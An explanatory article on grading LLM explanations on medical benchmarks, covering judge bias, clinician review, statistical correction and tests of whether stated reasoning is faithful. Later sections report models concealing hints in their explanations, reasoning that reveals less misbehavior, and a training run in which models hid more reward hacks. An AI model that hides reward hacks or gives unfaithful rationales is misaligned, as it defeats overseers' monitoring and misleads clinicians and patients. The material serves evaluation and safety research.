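The sample should include explanations for both right and wrong answers. Answer-only scoring can't detect unsound explanations for right answers, and these may be rare, so a small sample could miss almost all of them. A reasonable plan is to draw 200 explanations at random from the right answers and 100 from the wrong ones.

Two clinicians then independently grade every explanation, using the judge's written criteria, the patient note and the published rule for the calculator. They shouldn't see the model's name, each other's verdicts, the judge's verdict or whether the answer was marked right. The evaluator records how often the clinicians agree. The clinicians then discuss their disagreements and settle on one verdict for each explanation, which the evaluator compares with the judge's.

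A short trial round shows which criteria people can apply consistently. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) studied how well model judges find errors in solutions to physics problems. In their trial, six people graded 18 solutions. Pairs of graders agreed 86 percent of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43 percent of the time on which step was the first to go wrong. The graders also rated coherence, but 92 percent of the ratings were the same, so the team dropped that criterion.

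Clinicians' time limits the size of the sample. Zhou and colleagues timed three ways of grading explanations on MedThink-Bench. On average, text-similarity measures took 9 minutes, a judge model with 70 billion parameters 311 minutes, and people 3,708 minutes (about 62 hours). If these averages cover one model's answers to all 500 questions, a person spent about 7.4 minutes on each explanation and the judge model 37 seconds. Two clinicians who each graded 300 explanations at the human pace would need about 74 hours in total. At the $40 an hour that *From Scores to Steps* paid its medical experts, this would cost about $3,000.

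### Agreement on 46 responses

*From Scores to Steps* checked its step-wise judge on 46 responses. Two medical experts and two students from related fields graded each step, and the researchers calculated how often each pair of graders gave the same verdict.

| Graders compared | Formula (%) | Extracted values (%) | Arithmetic (%) | Final answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert and expert | 84.8 | 84.8 | 89.1 | 95.7 |
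| Judge and expert | 90.2 | 78.3 | 88.1 | 97.8 |
| Expert and student | 72.3 | 78.1 | 66.6 | 91.3 |

The judge agreed with the experts on 90.2 percent of formula verdicts and 78.3 percent of extraction verdicts, while the two experts agreed with each other on 84.8 percent of each. The judge was also one point behind the experts on arithmetic, although the paper describes extraction as the only step where it did worse than they did.

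These differences are too small to rank the judge against the experts. If 78.3 percent means 36 of 46 responses, it is only three responses below the two experts' 39 of 46. The 95 percent intervals (the ranges of true rates that fit each result) overlap, at about 64 to 88 percent for 36 of 46 and 72 to 92 percent for 39 of 46. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the 46 responses came from five calculators and some calculators may be easier for the judge to grade than others.

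Percent agreement can also look high when graders pass nearly everything. Suppose two graders each pass 90 percent of explanations at random. They will both pass 81 percent and both fail 1 percent, so they will agree 82 percent of the time without reading anything. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this. If p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance, then

kappa = (p − c) / (1 − c)

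An observed agreement of 84.8 percent gives a kappa of only 0.16 if each grader passes 90 percent of the items, but 0.70 if each passes half, where chance agreement is 50 percent. *From Scores to Steps* reports percent agreement for this sample but not pass rates, so readers can't calculate the kappa.

Sensitivity and specificity show whether a judge is too strict or too lenient, which kappa doesn't. Sensitivity is the share of sound explanations that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of unsound ones that it fails.

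The grading wasn't blind, which may have raised the agreement. The annotators' spreadsheet included the judge's verdicts, which they were instructed to assess after giving their own. Also, 35 of the 50 responses first drawn came from runs in which the model wrote code, so the check gives less evidence about the ordinary written explanations that the judge graded in the chain-of-thought runs.

The agreement figures cover each step separately, but a response counts as correct only if it passes all four. If disagreements at the four steps were independent, the judge and an expert would agree on all four verdicts for only 61 percent of responses, and the two experts would agree with each other equally often. The true figures are probably higher, since disagreements tend to fall on the same difficult responses. A benchmark that publishes an overall score should also measure agreement on the overall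 verdict.

### Lenient and strict judges

Zhou and colleagues had ten judges grade the same explanations by Llama-3.3-70B. Seven larger judges gave average scores between 0.522 and 0.553, while three small Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, gave averages between 0.704 and 0.891. Changing the judge could therefore shift a score by more than the 0.31 that separated the best and worst of the 12 models when experts graded them. Changing the prompt's wording had much less effect. GPT-4o-mini gave scores from 0.538 to 0.567 across five versions of its prompt.

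Small judges also tend to be lenient about final answers. In *SLMJury* (2026), 60 to 65 percent of the three best small judges' mistakes were wrong answers marked as correct.

A large judge can still be unusually strict. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) had three leading models look for solutions that reached an answer by a shortcut instead of the analysis the problem was meant to test. On the same 300 solutions, Gemini flagged 26.4 percent, Claude 25.8 percent and GPT-5.2 46.4 percent. The paper used a majority vote of the three, which limits the effect of one strict judge. But a vote can't correct mistakes that most of the judges share, and Gemini and Claude agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.81.

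*Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* also used a panel of three judges. Twenty clinicians rated 56 responses for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and the researchers compared these ratings with the panel's combined scores. The intraclass correlation coefficient, a measure of agreement for numeric ratings on which 1 is perfect, was 0.47 between the panel and the clinicians and 0.43 among the clinicians.

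This result only weakly supports the panel. BERTScore, a measure of text similarity, reached 0.44, which also slightly exceeded the agreement among clinicians. When clinicians agree this little, matching their level of agreement is an easy test. The responses were clinical notes and replies to patients' questions, so the result may not apply to explanations of a calculation.

Some biases are easier to prevent than to measure. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) warns that judges may favor their own outputs, so the model being tested shouldn't be on the panel. Li and colleagues also recommend hiding which model wrote each response and controlling for length. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the judges graded each criterion separately to avoid the halo effect, in which a good impression on one criterion raises the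 grades on others.

### How the final answer biases the judge

A judge may approve an explanation just because it ends with the right answer. *BiasScope* (2026) calls this "fallacy-oversight bias". Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested for it in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* by planting errors in 720 correct solutions to math problems. The table shows how often three judges accepted each version. R1-distill has 8 billion parameters, and the other two judges are larger.

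| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash (%) | Qwen3.6 (%) | R1-distill (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93 | 98 | 90 |
| One number changed in the middle, right answer kept | 93 | 98 | 92 |
| Only the final answer changed | 18 | 34 | 71 |
| Right answer replaced by the same wrong value throughout | 25 | 54 | 62 |

Changing a number in the reasoning had almost no effect on any judge's acceptance rate, while changing the final answer sharply lowered the rates of the two larger judges. Those two also accepted a wrong answer more often when the reasoning contained the same wrong value. Deleting the last quarter of the reasoning lowered acceptance by only 3 to 8 points.

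The test may overstate the problem for clinical calculations. A judge might reasonably treat one altered number as a typo, and Taşaltı and colleagues didn't check by hand whether each number affected later steps. In addition, four-fifths of the solutions were to competition problems, which take far more steps than calculating creatinine clearance. However, changing a number made little difference on the high-school exam problems either.

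Evaluators can easily run their own version on a medical benchmark by taking explanations that clinicians have judged sound and changing one input in each. For the 87-year-old man, they could change the creatinine to 1.7 and leave the result at 25.238. A judge that still passes most of the altered explanations isn't checking the values.

Yeadon and colleagues tested whether telling a judge the correct answer helps it grade solutions. They collected 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Physicists checked most of them for errors, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 checked them all. Of the 237 solutions, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer but an error in the reasoning. Eight judges graded the solutions with and without seeing the correct answer.

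When given the correct answer, the judges caught 30 percentage points more of the flawed solutions that ended in a wrong answer. Among the 24 flawed solutions that ended in a right answer, the share they caught fell by 8 points (the 95 percent interval runs from a fall of 20 to a rise of 3). So there is no sign that having the correct answer helped the judges catch the errors that answer-only scoring misses. Most of those errors were minor, and only two undermined the argument for the answer.

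In a second experiment, Yeadon and colleagues gave seven of the judges false reference answers. When the false reference matched a solution's wrong answer, the share of these flawed solutions that the judges flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true reference and 39 points lower than with no reference. In 177 cases, a judge had found the exact first error without a reference, but in 98 of them it passed the solution when given the false one. Claude Fable 5, the most accurate judge without a reference, went from flagging 83 percent of these solutions to flagging 19 percent.

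A false reference also made judges report errors that weren't there. When it conflicted with a flawless solution, the flagging rate rose by 58 points, and 83 percent of the new flags were for a step in the reasoning rather than the final answer. This is a serious risk for MedCalc-Bench, because about a quarter of the reference answers in its original version may have been wrong. A judge given those answers could grade sound explanations low and give plausible but false reasons.

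The judge should therefore grade the explanation without seeing the reference answer or the program's verdict on the answer. It can still use the note, the published formula and a checked list of required steps, since in MedThink-Bench such a list greatly improved the judge's agreement with experts. The rubrics in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) separate the two grades similarly. One rubric marks only the chosen option, and the other rates the reasoning from 0 to 5.

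Hiding the reference answer won't help a judge that can't solve the problem. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) argues that a model that struggles to tell whether an answer is right is unlikely to grade the reasoning reliably, because grading reasoning requires checking many steps. Having the judge answer the benchmark's questions is a quick first test.

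Benchmarks should also report the judge's accuracy separately for right and wrong answers. In the study by Yeadon and colleagues, the eight judges averaged 0.796 for balanced accuracy when given the correct answer. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of flawed solutions flagged and the share of flawless ones passed. A program that ignored the reasoning and flagged every wrong answer would have scored 0.888, but it would have missed all 24 flawed solutions with right answers.

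### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's errors

Suppose a judge passes 70 percent of a model's explanations, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70. It therefore passes 95 percent of the sound explanations and 30 percent of the unsound ones. If s is the true share of sound explanations, then

0.70 = 0.95s + 0.30(1 − s)

Solving for s gives the general correction, which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt from a method for imperfect diagnostic tests:

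s = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = 0.40 / 0.65 = 0.615

The estimated true rate of sound explanations is about 62 percent. Of 1,000 explanations, about 615 would be sound, and the judge would pass 584 of them. It would also pass about 116 of the 385 unsound ones, for a total of 700 passes.

The corrected rate is uncertain because the sensitivity and specificity come from a sample. If clinicians had graded 100 sound and 100 unsound explanations to measure them, the formula from Lee and colleagues would give a 95 percent interval of about 53 to 70 percent. If the clinicians had instead graded 200 explanations drawn at random and found 123 sound, the interval would be about 55 to 68 percent, which is narrower and doesn't depend on the judge.

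Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than clinicians alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85 percent, even with a very large test set. On Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot replies, none of the seven judges they examined met this condition, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

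The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for every model it grades, but they can differ. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured J, the correction's denominator, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 for responses from Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 for those from Gemma 3. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models made the worse one appear better. Each model therefore needs its own clinician-graded sample until the evaluator has shown that the rates are similar.

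The grader's error rates should also be measured separately for right and wrong answers. On solutions with right answers, the judges in the study by Yeadon and colleagues had an average balanced accuracy of 0.586 without the reference, or a J of about 0.17. Dividing by 0.17 makes any error in the numerator almost six times as large. When a judge is this inaccurate, only the estimate from the clinicians' sample is worth publishing.

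The way the evaluator draws the sample can also distort the error rates. Suppose clinicians grade 100 explanations that the judge passed and 100 that it failed, and find that 84 of the passed explanations and 10 of the failed ones are sound. The raw counts give a sensitivity of 84/94, or 89 percent, and a specificity of 90/106, or 85 percent. But if the judge passed 700 of 1,000 explanations overall, each passed explanation in the sample represents seven, and each failed one represents three. With those weights, the sensitivity is 95 percent and the specificity is 71 percent.

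### A reporting template

The main result is a table of answers against explanations. The counts below are invented for a model that answered 1,100 questions.

| | Sound explanation | Unsound explanation | No explanation grade | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 620 | 130 | 30 | 780 |
| Wrong answer | 25 | 265 | 30 | 320 |
| Total | 645 | 395 | 60 | 1,100 |

The answer score is 780 out of 1,100, or 70.9 percent. The judge graded the explanations for 750 of the 780 right answers and found 620 of those explanations sound, or 82.7 percent. If the other 30 were all sound, the share would be 83.3 percent, and if none were, it would be 79.5 percent.

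The program that filters out missing explanations should also catch unfinished responses. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026), an author reviewed nine disputed grades for math responses with no marked final answer. The judge was wrong in eight, each time because it credited a response that stopped before reaching an answer.

The second part of the report gives the details that readers need to interpret or repeat the evaluation.

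| Detail | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Dataset | MedCalc-Bench Verified, 1,100 test items, with release date and checksum |
| Answer matching | Within 5 percent for decimals from equations; exact for scores and dates |
| Model and prompt | Model version; zero-shot chain of thought, full text attached; no tools |
| Judge | Model version and full prompt; saw the note and formula but not the reference answer |
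| Ungraded explanations | 22 not written, 30 cut off, 8 with no verdict from the judge |
| Clinicians' sample | 200 random right answers with explanations; two clinicians, blind; their agreement and kappa |
| Judge's errors on that sample | Passed 147 of 155 sound explanations and failed 27 of 45 unsound ones |
| Clinicians' estimate | 77.5 percent of right answers had sound explanations (95 percent interval 71 to 83) |

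In this example, the judge's figure of 82.7 percent is too high because the judge passed 18 of the 45 unsound explanations. Correcting for its errors gives about 78 percent, close to the clinicians' estimate. The report should present the clinicians' figure as the main result for explanations and label the counts in the first table as the judge's. It should also include the same details for the 100 wrong answers in the sample.

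### When to use one combined score

The simplest combined score is the share of all questions for which the model gives both a right answer and a sound explanation. Here it is 620 out of 1,100, or 56.4 percent, before any correction for the judge's errors. This score is sensible for ranking models on a task that needs both, such as a calculation that a doctor will check before prescribing.

The combined score can hide differences that matter for other uses. Suppose one model gets 60 of 100 answers right and another gets 90, but each has 57 right answers with sound explanations. Their combined scores are equal, but the second model is clearly better for a hospital program that uses only the answers. A doctor who relies on the explanations would get a right answer with a sound explanation equally often from either model.

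A lenient judge also brings the combined score close to the answer score. Taşaltı and colleagues studied CoT-Pass@k, a combined score for math that counts a question as solved if at least one of several attempts has both a right answer and reasoning that the judge approves. With 64 attempts per question, this score was on average 19.7 points below the answer-only version for an older generation of models, but only 4.1 points below for a newer one. The newer models may reason better, but the judges missed too many planted errors for the score to establish this. Questions also pass easily because only one of the 64 attempts has to meet both conditions.

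Missing verdicts, by contrast, can make the gap between the two scores too large. One judge often reached its length limit before giving a verdict, and the metric treated those attempts as unapproved. For one group of models, the gap was 5.7 points, and up to 93 percent of it could have come from these unfinished judgments. Anyone who publishes a combined score should therefore also report the answer score and the number of missing verdicts.

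## Whether the stated reasoning produced the answer

A clinician can judge whether an explanation is sound, but usually can't tell whether it is faithful. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) includes a MedQA question that helps show the difference. A six-month-old boy with light skin and silver hair has had several bacterial infections, and some of his white blood cells contain large vacuoles. The right answer is option A, Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited immune disorder.

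Suppose the prompt also contains a hint that the answer is A, and the model chooses A because of it. The model can still write that silver hair, repeated infections and abnormal white blood cells point to Chediak-Higashi syndrome. That explanation is medically sound but unfaithful, because it leaves out the hint that decided the answer.

Occasionally the text alone shows that the stated reasoning didn't produce the answer. If a model copies the 87-year-old man's creatinine as 1.7 but reports a clearance of 25.238, the calculation it wrote gives 20.78, so it can't have produced the reported number. *Lightweight Language Models are Prone to Reasoning Errors*, which tested how models classify patients from short descriptions, looked for unfaithful reasoning only in responses with the right category, to avoid confusing it with incorrect reasoning. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning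 in large language models* (2026) recommends testing faithfulness in a separate experiment instead of scoring it on the grading rubric.

### Adding a misleading hint

In a hint test, researchers first ask the model a question without a hint and record its answer. They then ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as leukocyte adhesion deficiency for the boy with silver hair. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the explanation mentions the hint.

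Afolabi and colleagues ran this test on 100 MedQA questions with three commercial models. The hint stated outright which option was correct.

| Model | Fall in accuracy with a wrong hint (points) | Switched to the hinted option (%) | Explanations that mention the hint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 65 | 72 | Almost none |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 69 | 77 | 51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74 | 82 | Almost none |

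The main concern is that ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave medical reasons for answers they had changed because of the hint. They may have mentioned the hint in hidden reasoning, but a doctor wouldn't see that. Following the hint is less of a concern, because a model might reasonably treat such a blunt hint as reliable information.

Claude mentioned the hint in 51 percent of its explanations for the 100 questions with wrong hints, including any that rejected the hint. It chose the hinted option on 80 questions, so it mentioned the hint in between 31 and 51 of those 80 cases.

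The test is informative only if the cue changes the answer. Afolabi and colleagues also gave the models three worked examples in which option B was always correct, to see whether they would favor B. The models wrongly chose B only 1 or 2 percent of the time, and no explanation mentioned the pattern. Because the pattern had almost no influence on the answers, its absence from the explanations isn't a sign that they were unfaithful.

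Even when a model switches its answer after a hint, failing to mention the hint doesn't prove that its whole explanation is unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the explanation may only be incomplete. On non-medical questions that take several steps of reasoning, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful on other tests in some models. When models could generate more text, mentions of the hint rose to as much as 90 percent in some settings.

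Zaman and Srivastava also found that an unmentioned hint can affect the answer through the written steps. For example, a hint might lead a model to write about the features of leukocyte adhesion deficiency, and those sentences might then lead it to choose that option. The explanation would omit the hint but would still have helped produce the answer.

A model that passes the test by mentioning an obvious hint may still leave out subtler influences. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues that found models justifying their answers after the fact on ordinary prompts with no planted hint, at rates that varied widely between models.

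### Editing the written steps

Researchers can also edit the explanation instead of the question. They cut it short, insert a mistake or reword it, then give the model the question with the edited text and ask for a final answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier study that did all three with Claude models.

For the 87-year-old man, a researcher could change the creatinine in the model's written steps from 1.4 to 1.7 and cut the text off just before the result. If the model then answers 20.78, it used the written value. If it answers 25.24, it did not use that value, perhaps because it corrected the error from the patient note. A doctor would want that correction, so an unchanged answer isn't always a bad sign.

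Cutting the explanation short can give a result that is just as ambiguous. If a model gets the right answer from the first step alone, the other steps may be unnecessary, or the model may carry them out without writing them. A changed answer is clearer evidence that the model uses the written text. However, the test measures how the model responds to text someone else has altered, and the model may treat its own unedited reasoning differently.

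### Changing a patient detail

If an explanation calls a finding decisive, removing that finding from the question should often change the answer. The main difficulty is that several clinical findings can point to the same diagnosis. Without the silver hair, the boy's light skin and white blood cells would still suggest Chediak-Higashi syndrome. A model that had weighed all three findings could give the same answer, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignored the hair.

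Afolabi and colleagues asked each model for up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question. They then blacked out one quotation at a time in the question and asked it again. This removed patient details and left the written reasoning unchanged, although *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* describes it as removing reasoning steps. Only about 10 percent of the removals changed the answer.

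The paper also concludes that removing details improved answers more often than it harmed them, but its results don't support this. It compares the share of wrong answers that became right with the share of right answers that became wrong. ChatGPT-5 started with 92 right answers and only eight wrong ones, so a high rate of correction could involve very few answers. Removing details lowered its average accuracy by 2 points, which means that more answers became wrong than became right.

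Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test with six models on 150 MedQA questions. Each model named five clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers deleted them from the question one at a time. They report that deleting a cited concept changed the answer 23.3 percent of the time, although their results for the individual models average 25 percent. The rate was 21.2 percent for right answers and 39.8 percent for wrong ones. They suggest that models often reach right answers by a shortcut and justify them afterwards.

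Chance may explain much of this result. The researchers also asked each question ten times without changes and tried three rewordings of it. The table shows how often the answer changed in each case.

| Model | Same question repeated (%) | Question reworded (%) | One cited concept deleted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 8 | 14 | 33 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 17 | 30 | 28 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 27 | 51 | 28 |
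| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 16 | 25 |
| MedGemma-27B | 4 | 10 | 23 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 9 | 14 | 13 |

For GLM, OpenBioLLM and MiniMax, rewording the question changed the answer at least as often as deleting a concept. OpenBioLLM's answer changed almost as often when the researchers repeated the question unchanged. Models also tend to be less consistent on questions that are hard for them, which would raise the figure for wrong answers even if the cited concepts had no special effect. The rewordings are an imperfect comparison because some lost information. For example, one replaced a newborn's small jaw and cleft palate with "distinct facial features".

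In the worked example about this newborn, three deletions changed GPT-4o-mini's answer. Two of these were deletions of "DiGeorge syndrome" and "hypoparathyroidism", which are conclusions the model drew. Neither term appears in the case as the paper prints it, so it's unclear what the researchers deleted.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, reduce the role of chance by collecting 50 responses to each MedQA question. They estimate how much each patient detail affects the answers and how much the explanations imply that it does, then measure how closely the two sets of estimates agree, with 1 as perfect agreement. GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, with a 90 percent interval from 0.18 to 0.77, and the other models scored lower. On one question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanations never mentioned the patient's mental status on arrival, the detail that most affected its answers. A clinician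 grading those explanations for soundness might have had no reason to notice the omission.

Clinical calculators make this test more precise because the formula determines exactly how the answer should change. If an evaluator changes the 87-year-old man's creatinine from 1.4 to 1.7 in the note, a model that uses the Cockcroft-Gault equation should change its answer from 25.24 to 20.78. If it still answers 25.24, it may have remembered the original item. In a points score, removing heart failure should lower the total by that criterion's points, whatever else the patient has. The evaluator should also repeat the unchanged question several times to see how much the answer varies without any edit. A correct change shows that the detail affects the model's answer, but not that the model followed the steps it wrote.

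### Plausible explanations and faithful ones in ICD coding

Researchers who study explanations often call an explanation "plausible" if people find it convincing. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (Li, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) measured plausibility and faithfulness separately for programs that read hospital discharge summaries and assign diagnosis codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). Three of these programs use attention weights, which set how much each word or piece of a word contributes to a code. The study used the words and pieces with the highest weights as the program's rationale, or explanation.

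To test faithfulness, they ran each program on the rationale alone and then on the summary without it. If P is a measure of coding performance, then

sufficiency = P(full summary) − P(rationale alone)

comprehensiveness = P(full summary) − P(summary without the rationale)

A faithful rationale should have low sufficiency, meaning the program loses little performance when given only the rationale, and high comprehensiveness, meaning it loses a lot when the rationale is removed. Given only 200 pieces of text, 11 to 16 percent of the summary, the program PLM-ICD lost 10 percent of its performance on the 50 most common codes and 25 percent on the full set. It lost less than another program when the researchers removed its rationale, possibly because other passages contain the same information.

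To test plausibility, the researchers compared the rationales with passages that medical professionals had marked in 150 summaries. PLM-ICD's rationales scored between 0.5 and 8.8 percent on four versions of the F1 score, while passages chosen by Google's Gemini 2 Flash scored between 21.6 and 37.3 percent. Length accounts for part of this gap. The professionals marked about 13 pieces of text per code on average, so a rationale of 200 pieces could score only about 12 percent even if it contained all of them. With 50 pieces, PLM-ICD still scored 8.1 percent on exact matches, against 29.4 percent for Gemini.

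The passages that best matched the professionals' choices came from Gemini, which hadn't assigned the codes. The researchers gave it a code and asked it to find supporting text. Its passages may be good evidence for the code, but they can't show why PLM-ICD assigned it. The study also didn't test whether the passages reflect Gemini's own decisions. A medical benchmark that compares a model's explanation with an expert's has the same limitation, because a close match shows only that the model can write what an expert would write.

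### Reasoning that models don't write down

A model that can solve a problem without writing any steps doesn't need its explanation to reach the answer. *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability* reported in 2024 that GPT-4 was similarly accurate when prompted to use different styles of diagnostic reasoning. One possible explanation it raised was that GPT-4 reached its answer first and then wrote it up in the requested style.

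In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied what makes models harder to monitor through their written reasoning. They measured how well models reason without written steps and how well they can control what their written reasoning contains. Models that predicted text better after their initial training also reasoned better without written steps, and some architecture changes improved this ability too. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over the written reasoning. Wang and colleagues expect both trends to make more capable models harder to monitor.

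They call these two abilities imperfect proxies for how well someone can monitor a model. A model that could calculate creatinine clearance silently might still write out the steps and use them. OpenAI has also seen a decline in a more direct test. According to its system card for Astra, quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, the model's written reasoning revealed less about its misbehavior than earlier models' reasoning did about theirs.

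A model's written reasoning can be complete without being faithful. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures whether people can follow the reasoning and whether it contains every step they would need to reach the answer, but treats faithfulness as a separate property. For example, an explanation of creatinine clearance could be clear and complete even if the model had worked out the answer before writing it.

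Asking a model for only the answer can help identify where its stated reasoning is likely to have produced the answer, provided that the model can't reason before it replies. GPT-4 did much better on MedCalc-Bench when it wrote out steps, so the steps probably contributed to many of its right answers. If a model also gets an item right without writing steps, an evaluator has less reason to assume that the written calculation produced the answer.

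### Using explanation grades to train a model

If a benchmark uses a language model to grade explanations, a developer may want to use those grades as a reward when training another model. This could teach that model to reason better. But the grades depend only on the text of the explanation, so they would also reward the model for writing convincing explanations for answers it reached in some other way.

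According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), rewarding written reasoning might make it less faithful, but it could also make models reason more safely and help people supervise tasks whose results are hard to check. The paper adds that grading only the final reply may not prevent the loss of faithfulness. The same model writes the hidden reasoning and the reply, so training that changes one can change the other.

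Google found evidence of this risk in a small training run that it didn't use for any released model. The run accidentally penalized the model for discussing reward hacks in its written reasoning. Reward hacks are ways to earn a reward without doing the task as intended. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

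If those features track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, and disclosed ones would have fallen from 89 to 80. The model would still have disclosed most of its hacks, but anyone who counted only the disclosed ones would have thought its behavior had improved. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty caused the decline. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what models write in their reasoning.

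Such training doesn't always have a visible effect. OpenAI accidentally graded the written reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, during training and found no clear decline in how well it could monitor them. It couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it still expects that enough of this grading would make monitoring harder.

A medical developer could easily make the same mistake. A judge might mark down explanations that cite the diagnosis suggested in a referral letter, because a model should reason from the patient's findings. The model could then earn higher grades either by ignoring the suggestion or by following it without mentioning it. A developer who trains on explanation grades should therefore run a hint test before and after training, and keep its results out of the reward. If the model follows wrong suggestions as often as before but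 mentions them less, the training has made its explanations less faithful.

### When a sound explanation is enough

A clinician who checks every explanation may not need it to be faithful. If a doctor finds that the inputs, formula and arithmetic for the 87-year-old man are right, the result is right, even if the model remembered the number and wrote the calculation afterwards. A hospital coder may not need a faithful explanation either, if its only use is to help them find the passage in a long summary that supports a diagnosis code.

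Checking an answer against its explanation works best when the explanation contains everything the answer depends on and the reader has the knowledge, records and time to check it. A diagnosis is harder to verify than a calculation, because a list of true findings may leave out one that points to a different disease. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a radiology study, notes that explanations can help physicians verify a suggested diagnosis but that the effect of different formats is unclear.

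Patients usually can't check this themselves. Afolabi and colleagues had five physicians and ten laypeople rate three models' replies to 30 health questions from an online forum. The physicians found clear differences in accuracy and completeness, while the laypeople rated all three about equally well. A convincing explanation could therefore lead a patient to trust an answer that a physician would question.

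Faithfulness matters more when people use explanations to predict what a model will do with other patients. Hospital staff might read 200 sound explanations and decide that doctors no longer need to review each result. If the model had relied on cues present in those 200 cases, its answers could be wrong where the cues are missing or misleading. Unfaithful explanations can also mislead developers trying to find out why a model makes mistakes, and auditors checking whether it treats patients differently because of their race or insurance.

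A doctor using a model for a second opinion may need its explanations to be faithful, even if the doctor checks every one. Suppose a referral letter suggests pneumonia, and the model agrees, citing the fever, the cough and the X-ray findings. All of these may be in the record, but if the model chose pneumonia because of the letter, its agreement adds little to the first doctor's opinion. One way to avoid this is to remove the suggested diagnosis before giving the model the case.
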